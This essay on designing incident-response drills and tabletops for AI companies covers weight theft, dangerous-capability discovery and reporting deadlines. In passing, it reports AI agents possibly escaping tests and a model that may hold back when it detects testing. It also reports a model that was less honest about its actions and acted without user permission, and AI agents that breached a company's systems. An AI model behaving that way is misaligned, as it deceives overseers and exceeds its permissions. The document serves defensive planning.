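A company that has practised explaining a disaster to legislators may give clearer answers in the days and weeks after one, but that practice won't help an engineer find the right account to cut off in the first hour. Curi was writing about the political aftermath, so her article can't show how much effort the companies put into rehearsing that first hour. She does report that senior people have found time for scenario planning, so a shortage of executives' time is a poor excuse for neglecting the rest of the response.

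The companies' planners considered two causes of a disaster. AI agents might escape from a company's internal tests, or someone might find a harmful use for a model that is already available. An escape calls for stopping the tests. If someone uses an available model in an attack, the company may hear about it from somebody else and may not know at first whether its own model was involved.

Curi describes a recent example from findings by the security company CrowdStrike. A hacker allegedly used AI tools based on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Shutting down Claude would not have prevented the theft. An exercise based on this case could begin with a call from a security company that knows only a few details. Players would have to search their own records, work out what their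 model had contributed, and decide whom to tell before journalists reported that the model had carried out the whole attack.

If the insiders are right about the timing, a company that holds quarterly exercises will have time for two to four before a major event. It could correct a contact list or grant a missing permission after each one, but it might not have time to rebuild a computing cluster so that someone can shut down one part without stopping the rest.

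### Exercises run by governments and institutes

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, held the US government's first tabletop with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 people from government agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. CISA held a second tabletop that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies can share information about attacks on AI systems.

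The playbook is a rare published product of an AI exercise. But sharing information under it is voluntary, and a discussion cannot show whether a company's lawyers would let its engineers send the details during an attack. A functional exercise could test this by having a company send a mock report through the real channel while observers record how long the lawyers take to approve it and whether the agency can act on what it receives.

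RAND's Day After exercises focus on government decisions. Players discuss how to respond to an invented AI crisis. RAND had held 52 sessions by October 2025. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, players face damaging cyberattacks without knowing at first who or what is responsible. Who is responsible matters because a government might threaten a hostile state or arrest a criminal, but neither threats nor arrests would help against AI agents that nobody controls.

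Running so many sessions makes gaps in the government's planning easier to identify than a single large exercise does. One group of players may overlook an option because they had a bad day, but if most groups overlook it, the cause is probably a gap in planning. However, the sessions only show what people choose in a discussion, when no real power station is failing and nobody has to carry out the decision.

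In 2026, RAND held exercises with German, Dutch and French officials. Players who had no agreed thresholds debated what they were facing. American nuclear plants avoid much of this debate by defining their emergency levels in advance. Governments could do something similar, for example by agreeing that a specific group of officials will meet within an hour if there is unexplained activity by AI agents at two electricity companies on the same day.

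Such a threshold would determine when to meet and who attends, but not who was behind the attack. Some of the debate in these exercises may have been a sensible response to limited evidence, and better thresholds would not prevent that debate. An evaluator could distinguish debate about whether the event counted as an emergency from debate about its cause by recording how long players spent on each.

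### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules on reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
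|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

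The California deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, and the EU deadlines start when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. Staff could easily disagree about when either happened. An alert might appear on Monday, an engineer might suspect a theft on Tuesday, and an investigator might confirm it on Friday. In an exercise, the lawyer could write down when each deadline started, and an evaluator could compare those times with the engineers' messages.

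California and the EU also have different rules for reporting a theft of model weights. Under California's SB 53, as enacted, the theft is a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Under the EU code, a serious breach that includes the theft of weights is reportable even if nobody has been hurt. A company that rehearses only the California rule might conclude that it has nothing to report and miss the European deadline.

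These deadlines are much too long to show whether a company responds well. A company that took a week to cut off a thief's account could still file its California report on time. Managers also tend to practise what a regulator can check, so the deadlines may lead them to rehearse the paperwork thoroughly and spend little time practising how to stop the theft.

Neither set of rules appears to require companies to commit publicly to exercises. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to meet the baseline requirements of both, and it evidently saw no need to include such a commitment. This evidence is indirect because it relies on one company's reading of the rules. For the EU, the framework is also only a public summary of a fuller document, which might cover exercises.

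The US government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported that December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to put it into practice by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

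Those standards could include exercises, but a rule that only required one a year would probably lead to the same box-ticking as compulsory fire drills. A more useful rule would have an auditor pick three faults from the last exercise and ask to see each correction pass a retest. This would take an afternoon, and a company could not prepare for it by holding an easier exercise.

### Much discussion, few published results

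The exercises that companies and governments have described publicly are mostly discussions. This is a reasonable way to start, because some participants are still working out who decides what. But discussions don't test tools, permissions or contact lists.

Security testing fills part of this gap. In 2024, Anthropic published plans for stronger safeguards in which outside experts would simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through suppliers' software. If the defenders aren't warned, such a test is close to a no-notice functional exercise and can measure how soon they notice an intruder. But it may end before anyone has to ask the chief executive to cut off customers.

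Companies have good reason to keep some exercise results secret. A thief could learn from a published response time how long he has to copy the files, and from a list of uncorrected faults where to start. But a company could withhold those details and still publish information that would help a thief very little, such as how many exercises it held, of what kind, how many faults they revealed, and how many corrections passed a retest within 90 days.

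After the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of model tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Its public history of the policy contains no similar account of an exercise.

Anthropic also has a suitable place for one in its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees and has promised an outside review in certain cases. The public version could contain the totals, while employees and reviewers could see the response times and the faults not yet fixed. Some of those employees would have taken part in the exercises and could object if the report made a bad result sound good.

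A company could make a commitment that outsiders can check, such as having its on-call engineers stop a test copy of a model twice a year, without advance notice, and giving an outside reviewer the raw response times. Two tests a year would be too few to prove that the team is reliable, but they could show which faults the company has found and fixed.

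## Rehearsing the theft of model weights

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the company's products keep working and nothing appears to be missing. The company may not notice for months, or it may find a suspicious transfer and never learn what it contained. If a thief has a copy, nobody can take it back. Participants in an exercise therefore have to rehearse stopping a copy that may still be in progress, and making decisions for months afterwards about a theft that nobody has confirmed.

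A company can end unauthorised use of its model much more easily than it can end the use of stolen weights. In April 2026, outsiders were reported to have been using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through the systems of one of the company's suppliers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic was investigating and had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. A company can close a misused account, but a thief who has the weights can run the model on other computers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

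### Cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The public cases closest to a theft of model weights are a theft of trade secrets at Google, a hidden recording device at OpenAI and an intrusion at Anthropic. Nobody is known to have taken weights in any of them.

The Department of Justice alleged that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. According to the indictment, Google already had a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. In December 2023, Google's investigators noticed an upload, but Ding gave them an innocent explanation. On 29 December, 19 months after the first alleged upload, Google learned that he was leading another company and revoked his network access, according to Jones, a reporter for The Register. Google collected his laptop and phone six days later.

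The Department of Justice first counted more than 500 copied files, then more than 1,000 in a later indictment. A company that has just discovered a theft should therefore expect its first estimate to be wrong, and probably too low.

A court convicted Ding in 2026, but a judge threw out part of the conviction that August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets, which the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Responders can close an account without knowing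 whether a government is involved, and they are unlikely to establish that in the first hour if prosecutors could not prove it at trial.

OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the company added a camera, which filmed an engineer checking where the device had been. OpenAI dismissed the engineer on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day. The company has found no sign that he took model weights.

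He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The court has since released him on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). If the allegations are true, OpenAI obtained useful evidence by waiting. It could wait because staff had already found the device. But a company that lets a suspicious transfer continue to watch it could lose the whole file.

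In October 2026, security researchers at a startup called Cathedral disclosed that their AI agents had reached some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through software from other suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents read meeting transcripts and internal chat messages, including some about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but not the model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

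Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing. If a company can't get a full account from researchers who reported themselves, it will know far less about what a thief did. The case also shows why responders need a separate way to communicate, since an intruder who can read staff chat could follow the investigation as it happens.

### From the first alert to the following months

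The leaders and experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. A playbook for weight theft can follow the order in which decisions usually arise.

The engineer on call has to decide whether a transfer is odd enough to treat as a suspected theft. The company can set a rule in advance, for example that a transfer counts as suspected theft if the account reading the weight files has no current reason to use them. Somebody else should check any explanation the account's owner gives against the records, because Google's investigators were also given an explanation.

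**Cutting access before the facts are known.** The engineer can suspend one account without approval. Isolating the storage that holds the weights may stop a training run or interrupt service to customers, so the engineer should first call the on-call decision-maker, an executive with the authority to accept that disruption. If neither the decision-maker nor her deputy answers within five minutes, the engineer should have permission to go ahead. Cutting access may warn a thief, who could then destroy evidence, but the company should delay and watch only if it has already made sure that no more data can leave.

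The time available depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

Copying time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the company limits transfers out of that storage to 2 billion bits a second. A full copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Suppose also that an alert appears after 10 minutes, the engineer opens it within 5 minutes, and the response takes another 15. By then the thief has copied a little less than a quarter of the file. If the limit were ten times as high, the copy would finish in about 13 minutes, before the engineer had opened the alert. More drills would not help in that case, so the company should lower the limit first, much as a school should replace a lock that teachers struggle to use.

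The calculation covers only fast theft. Ding's uploads were spread over almost a year, and a faster response to alerts would not have stopped the ones that triggered no alert.

Before anyone wipes or restarts a machine, an investigator should copy its logs to storage that the suspect account cannot reach. One person should also keep a written timeline of what the responders did, so that investigators don't later mistake the responders' commands for the thief's. Investigators may also need old logs. If Google had kept its logs for only a year, it could not have used them in late December 2023 to reconstruct the first seven months of Ding's uploads.

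Everyone with access to the weights could be involved in the theft, including the people who would normally investigate it. The thief could also be using an innocent employee's account. Thiergart argues that companies should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat, so the list of suspects should include AI agents that can access the storage. Before the response team first meets, a lawyer can check whether any member's account or approvals appear in the evidence.

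**Telling executives and the authorities.** The first message should separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects. OpenAI referred the recording device to the FBI, and a company that suspects its weights were stolen would probably want to involve the FBI early too because, unlike a company, investigators can search a home. The lawyer should note when the company learned each fact, because legal reporting deadlines may already be running.

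**Planning for misuse of the stolen model.** The company has to assume that whoever has the copy can use all the model's abilities without its safeguards. Staff can list the most dangerous abilities the model showed in pre-release tests and warn the people who could prepare for them. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for instance, the company could use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used programs and report them to their maintainers. It should also protect its next model, which the same thief may want.

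### A short drill on the fixed steps

The first exercise is a drill that takes about 20 minutes. Planners create a test account and a large dummy file, stored the same way as real weights but away from them. Two engineers take part, so one can make the call while the other works on the account.

| Step | Time limit | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the on-call decision-maker by a separate channel | 5 minutes | She answers and repeats the name of the account and the file |
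| Revoke the test account's credentials | 5 minutes | The account cannot log in again, and its open connections have closed |
| Isolate the storage | 15 minutes | Nobody can copy the dummy file out, and no other storage has lost service |

All three timers start when an engineer opens the alert, so the whole response should take no more than 15 minutes. The second step has a two-part test because the engineers could suspend an account with one command and still leave an existing connection open.

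The separate channel can be as simple as a phone for everyone on call that doesn't depend on the company's login system, along with a printed list of numbers. An engineer who receives an instruction on that phone should call back on the printed number before carrying it out, in case the caller is the intruder. Nobody should mention the drill in staff chat while it is running. An observer can search the chat afterwards and count any message about the drill as an error.

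New engineers should do the drill three times within two weeks, before they go on call. After that, everyone on call should repeat it every quarter and after any large change to the storage system. In some rounds, the decision-maker should not answer, so the engineer has to call the deputy. In others, the transfer should turn out to be legitimate. The alerts should carry an exercise label, and at least one round a year should take place at night or on a weekend.

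The studies of lockdown drills and CPR support repeated practice and closely spaced first sessions, but the quarterly interval is a guess. The 15-minute limit comes from the calculation above, so a company with larger files or a slower connection could allow more time. The five-minute limits, the separate phone and the rule about calling back are judgement calls. The Anthropic case is a good reason to want a separate channel, but it is not evidence that this one would work.

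### A three-hour tabletop on the decisions

The second exercise is a tabletop for the head of security and her deputy, an infrastructure engineer, the head of research, a lawyer, the head of personnel and the chief executive. The facilitator spends ten minutes explaining the rules and then hands out five injects (new developments in the scenario). The last 25 minutes are for the debrief.

| Time | Inject | Decision |
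|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Overnight, a researcher's account read the weights of an unreleased model, and 600 gigabytes left the storage. A backup was due that night, but backups are usually about 400 gigabytes. | Is this a suspected theft, and should the engineer suspend the account? |
| 0:35 | The researcher confirms that she started the backup but cannot explain its size. Isolating the storage would ruin a training run that is two days from finishing. | Should the company isolate the storage now? |
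| 1:05 | The deputy head of security approved the transfer, and last week he looked up the rule that triggers the alert. Both could have been part of his job. | Does he stay on the response team, and who takes over his work? |
| 1:40 | A security company reports that somebody online is offering to sell the model. The sample answers resemble the model's, but they also resemble those of an older, public one. | Whom does the company tell, and what does it tell them? |
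| 2:10 | Thirty days have passed. Investigators have accounted for all but 90 gigabytes, the logs for one night are missing, and no copy has appeared. | Does the company act as though someone has the model, and for how long? |

The first inject should go only to the engineer, mixed with several routine alerts, so that the others learn about the transfer only if the engineer tells them. The third goes only to the lawyer, who then has to raise it in front of the deputy or find a way to speak to the head of security privately. OpenAI lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, so a real theft could also involve an approver who was careless or was deceived by the thief.

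The deputy must agree to this role before the exercise. If the other players decide to remove him, he should join the evaluators and watch whether anyone else can do his work. The team may find that only he knows how to search the storage logs, or that he still receives its messages an hour after being removed. The company needs to correct either fault, whatever the players thought of the evidence against him.

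Before they discuss each inject, players should privately write down how likely they think it is that the weights have left the company. If one player writes 5% and another 80%, they need to discuss the evidence before they argue about what to do. Written estimates also keep the chief executive from influencing everyone else by speaking first.

The planners should not decide who took the weights, or whether anyone did. Players who expect a solution will wait for the inject that reveals it, and a real incident may never be solved. Without a set answer, the evaluator can't mark players on whether they guessed correctly, but can record who made each decision, how long it took, the reasons given, and whether anyone set a date to reconsider it. A good response to the last inject would name the precautions that continue, who pays for them, and what evidence would be enough to end them.

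Most of this design is based on judgement. Participants in much shorter cybersecurity tabletops wanted more time, but no study shows that three hours or five injects is best. The design gives players different information and mixes in routine alerts to address known weaknesses of tabletops and police training. The exercise may not improve anyone's judgement, but it can reveal gaps the company can fix, such as having no rule for excluding a suspect or no one to stand in for the deputy.

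### Could the exercise help a thief?

The players in this exercise include the people with the most access, and an insider could learn a good deal from it. If the steps are kept secret from engineers, though, they can't practise them.

The company can make its scenario documents much less useful to a thief, while keeping them almost as useful for training, by starting each scenario with the alert. Players need to know that an account is copying files, but not how the thief got the password or avoided other controls. Planners should also test the response against a thief who knows the procedure. If knowing that an engineer will revoke an account within five minutes makes the theft easy, the control is weak and the company should fix it.

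The remaining secrets are mainly the exact alert rules, the measured response times and the uncorrected faults. Only the planners and the people who fix the faults need to see them together. An engineer on call can know the steps and the time limits without knowing that the night shift failed twice last month. Cathedral's agents reached both chat messages and meeting transcripts, so the planners should keep these records out of staff chat and turn off automatic recording and transcription during the tabletop. They should also keep the records out of the ordinary document system and away from AI agents that work on the company's systems. The executives' usual conference room may not be private either.

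The company should log who opens the scenario file and set an alert for unexpected readers. If the scenario leaks before the tabletop, the planners can change the account, the amounts and the person under suspicion in an afternoon. Fixing the faults on a leaked list takes much longer, which is a good reason to correct the worst ones before writing a detailed report.

### Could suspicion damage trust?

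An exercise that treats a colleague as a suspect could make staff warier of one another, and real suspicion can fall on the wrong person. The lawyer for the arrested OpenAI engineer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). No court has decided the case yet, and a company that suspects an employee will usually have less evidence than the prosecutors do.

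A fixed rule for who steps aside from the investigation is fairer than letting the chief executive decide whom to trust. Anyone whose account, approval or project appears in the evidence could step aside, on full pay and without any finding against them, until someone independent has checked their involvement. The rule has to apply to the head of security and the chief executive too. Staff should hear about it long before an incident, and the tabletop can put a different role under suspicion each year. An engineer who has to step aside in a real investigation may find it less humiliating if senior people have done so in exercises.

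The rule should never depend on nationality, which would be unfair. Thiergart also estimates from her own contacts that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and she notes that the companies may be unable to replace them. If an exercise taught managers to suspect those employees, the harm to the company could outweigh the gain in security.

No study has measured how exercises on insider theft affect trust. A company could ask staff anonymously, before and after the tabletop, whether they would report a colleague's unusual data transfer and whether they would report their own mistake. Willingness to report their own mistakes may matter more, because an engineer who has accidentally exposed a password can warn the company before any alert appears. If fewer people say after the exercise that they would admit such a mistake, the planners should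 drop the suspect from the scenario and practise the rest.

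## Rehearsing the discovery of a dangerous capability

When a model may have become dangerous, the first step is rarely as obvious as it is in a suspected data theft. Staff may have only a test result, and they may disagree about what it means. In a suspected theft, an engineer who sees files leaving the company can cut off an account before anyone knows who is responsible.

The first sign of a dangerous capability can come from the company's own tests before a release, or from outsiders afterwards. OpenAI expects to hear of possible safety incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. A customer might send in a worrying conversation. An outside researcher might find that a released model, unchanged but given better software tools, can do more than the company's testers ever saw. By then, millions of people may be using it.

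### Why the evidence is incomplete

Capability thresholds describe real-world harm, which nobody can safely test for directly. A model reaches the middle of OpenAI's three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. Because OpenAI can't let beginners try this, it uses tests that approximate the ability and sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached the threshold.

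A reassuring score may also understate what a model can do. Testers may not have found the best way to elicit its capabilities, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on them. A model may even detect that it is being tested and hold back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks.

OpenAI has dealt with this uncertainty by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible if adding unneeded safeguards does much less harm than leaving out needed ones. But OpenAI describes this as something it has done, without committing to always do it, and its framework doesn't define how sure staff must be before they rule a threshold out. The final finding rests on a "holistic judgment", so two executives could both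 follow the framework and disagree.

Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a capability threshold. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, only nine had set capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

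AI companies have nothing like nuclear plants' emergency levels for most dangerous capabilities, so drilling a fixed routine would cover only a small part of the response. Staff can drill whom to call and how to restrict access to the model. They also need to practise deciding what an ambiguous result means as a launch approaches.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are strong at exploiting software flaws, in February 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had better safeguards against cyberattacks and made them generally available. On 30 September, Google similarly limited Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to vetted cybersecurity experts for the time being, according to *Google restricts access to new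 AI model over safety concerns* (eNCA, 2026).

Both companies found an option between releasing a model and shelving it, which is to give it to defenders first. Defenders can then repair software flaws before attackers use the same model to look for them. This would probably work less well for a biological threat, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing most software.

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The cancelled launch had been only days or weeks away, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking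 the user's permission.

OpenAI was worried about how the model behaved, and no capability threshold seems to have been involved. But the case is useful to planners because researchers raised a problem shortly before a launch and the company acted on it. A scenario with the same timing would be plausible.

### From the first score to a call to the government

An evaluator who sees a worrying score has to tell someone who can act on it. A company could require her to inform, within an hour, the head of testing and one person outside the team that built the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

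Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. This could help an evaluator whose manager ignores her. But a manager who reads an ambiguous score optimistically may not have breached the policy, so the company also needs a way for staff to report disagreements that don't involve a breach.

Next, someone has to decide whether to repeat the test. Repeating it with new questions helps show whether the first score was luck, and repeating it with better tools and instructions helps show whether the testers had underestimated the model. The company should set the number of repeats beforehand. Otherwise, managers could keep ordering new tests until one produced a reassuring result.

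Precautions shouldn't wait for the second result, because limits on internal use take only hours to impose and are easy to lift. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic has already accepted such limits on one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Testers could use those two weeks to investigate an unclear result before research teams start to depend on the model. If the model is still being trained, executives also have to ask whether further training would strengthen the capability.

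Security staff can tighten access to the weights on the same day, since a thief would gain more from a model with a dangerous ability. They might limit read access to the people and AI agents that need the files that week. This restriction is easy to lift too.

The release decision is harder to reverse. Executives can go ahead with the release, offer the model only to vetted users, or wait for better safeguards. If the model is already public, they can restrict risky uses, but they can't undo what people have done with it.

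The last decision is when to tell the government. The incident-reporting deadlines in California and the European Union mostly concern actual harm or security breaches, so a test result alone may not trigger any of them. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. This promise covers automated research and AI systems that might sabotage important work, but not an unreleased model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company could set its own rule, such as calling the responsible agency if a second test fails to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, or immediately if the model is already public.

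### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

Government officials would probably want that call early. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes Viral Uplift, an exercise that RAND ran ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

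The exercise belongs to the Day After series, in which players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on security. According to RAND, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players discuss options their staffs have supposedly prepared, then recommend one to the president. Each session lasts two hours. Rich Girven of RAND says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

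The players' recommendations depended on how they answered a few disputed questions: whether AI merely increases existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, when to threaten or escalate against another state, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for monitoring of how such weapons spread and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Shenk and colleagues propose playbooks that would use these capabilities to address the disputed questions.

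Early warning was bound to appeal to players in a scenario that included a pandemic, and in a discussion they don't have to pay for what they request. Hospital surveillance can detect a virus only after it has infected someone, whereas an AI company's test result might give a warning months before anyone misused the model. A government that wants early warning should therefore tell companies whom to call and what evidence justifies a call.

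Company executives are likely to have a version of the first dispute. Some will argue that the model only repeats what an expert could already find, and others that it gives beginners expert help. A tabletop exercise can bring out that disagreement before it delays a real decision.

### A tabletop with a launch eight days away

The company in this exercise uses a 200-question test as a proxy for a dangerous ability. The players don't need to see the questions, and the planners should not invent any that describe how to do harm. The threshold is a score of 60%. Under a rule the company wrote in advance, staff treat the threshold as crossed unless the top of the 95% margin of error is below 60%. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards, which would take three weeks to finish. The launch is in eight days, so applying the rule means launching at least 13 days late.

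The head of testing, a safety specialist and two evaluators sit in one room. The chief executive, the heads of research, product and security, and a lawyer sit in another. The testers can reach the executives only through a one-page report. The head of testing takes it to the executives' room, presents it and stays there for the rest of the exercise.

| Time | Inject | Who receives it | Decision |
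|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | The model answered 112 of 200 questions correctly, or 56%, with a margin of error of 7 points. | Testing room | Whom do the testers tell, and do they repeat the test? |
| 0:25 | With better software tools, the model answered 27 of 40 questions, up from 23 on the same questions. | One evaluator | Does her evidence go into the report? |
| 0:45 | The one-page report arrives. | Executives | Do they limit internal use, tighten security or delay the launch? |
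| 1:15 | A rival launches a model with few safeguards and says it has the same ability. | Executives | Does this change the decision? |
| 1:40 | On 200 new questions, the model answered 116 correctly. | Both rooms | Is the threshold crossed, and who tells the government? |

The margin of error comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

Margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. With 112 correct answers out of 200, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the range runs from 49% to 63%. A model whose true rate was exactly 60% would score 56% or less about 14% of the time. The rule therefore requires the company to treat the threshold as crossed, even though the score is below it.

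The result is still unclear after the second test. The two tests together give 228 correct answers out of 400, or 57%, with a margin of about 5 points, so the range still reaches 62%. If the model kept scoring 56%, the company would need about 600 questions before the top of the range fell below 60%. Writing that many questions before the model was ready would be a better fix than training executives to debate the results of a 200-question test.

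Adding more test questions would not resolve the dissenting evaluator's objection, though. The margin of error covers only chance in the choice of questions, and her evidence suggests that the testers used the wrong tools. With her tools the score was 68%, but on so few questions that the margin of error is about 15 points. Planners should tell her to object once, in writing, and let her decide whether to press the point.

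The rival's launch is adapted from RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Officials in those exercises also disputed thresholds. In the second round, a competing model with equivalent abilities became available for anyone to download, and the officials lost their leverage over the first model. Something similar has already happened to Anthropic, which said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

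Someone will probably say that a delay no longer protects anyone. This may be partly true, but the rival's claim could be advertising, and a second dangerous model can still reach people who would not have used the first. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the risk report. Executives elsewhere could check whether their own rules have a similar requirement before relying on the argument.

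### Making deference visible

As in the theft tabletop, players in the executives' room write privately before each discussion. Here they record a decision and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%, then do so again afterwards. Their answers go to an evaluator from outside the company, because players who expect the chief executive to read them may write what he wants to see.

Suppose four of six players first write "delay", while the chief executive and the head of product write "launch". The chief executive speaks first, and three of the four end up switching to "launch". No new evidence arrived in between, so they may have deferred to him, or they may have heard a good argument. The evaluator can ask each of them to write down what changed their mind, and check how confident they were in their first answer. Someone who was 90% sure of a delay, gave it up within ten minutes and can't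 name a reason has probably deferred. In the next exercise the chief executive could speak last, although one comparison between two small groups would prove little.

### Scoring a decision with no right answer

The planners again leave the central question open, in this case whether the model is dangerous, so the evaluator scores how the players reached their decision.

| Measure | What the evaluator records | Poor result |
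|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes from the report's arrival to a decision with a named owner | The launch stays on schedule because nobody decided |
| Use of the rule | Whether players looked up the rule and followed it | They set it aside without recording who approved this and why |
| Dissent | How many of the evaluator's main points the chief executive can repeat | He knows only that "testing raised some questions" |
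| Review | What evidence would change the decision, and when players will look again | No date and no condition |

Executives who agree in three minutes may not have read the report, so a fast decision can be a poor one. The evaluator can reward speed on precautions that are easy to reverse, such as limiting internal use. The decision about the launch only has to come before the next inject.

Departing from the rule shouldn't automatically count as a failure either. An executive may have a good reason, such as a fault in the test, but he should have to state the reason and sign it. If players depart from the rule in every exercise, the company either has a bad rule or doesn't intend to follow it.

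To score dissent, the planners list the evaluator's points in advance. This scenario has four: the model did better with her tools, she tried only 40 questions, any customer could get the same tools, and she believes the model has crossed the threshold. An observer checks which points are in the one-page report and then asks the chief executive, without notes, what the testers disagreed about. If the report contains all four but he remembers only one, the company should change how executives receive bad news. If the report contains only one, the other three were dropped in the testing room.

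### When real money is at stake

Executives may be more willing to delay a launch in an exercise than in a real crisis. In an exercise, the delay has no consequences for the business, and caution makes a good impression on an outsider taking notes. A real delay can mean losing revenue, customers and perhaps the company's lead over its rivals.

The cases from 2026 show that companies sometimes delay when real money is at stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. In November he announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue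 or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

These examples are a biased sample. Amodei was defending his company against critics, and companies have little reason to announce that they overruled a worried evaluator and launched on time. The public delays may also have benefited the companies. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to be accountable. Delaying a release is easier for an executive who can expect praise for caution than for one whose delay will go unnoticed.

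A tabletop exercise can reproduce some of the pressure to launch. The finance department can supply its real estimate of the cost of each week's delay and the names of the waiting customers. The head of product should argue for the launch as forcefully as he would in a real launch decision. The exercise will still make the company look somewhat more cautious than it is, because no one's bonus is at risk.

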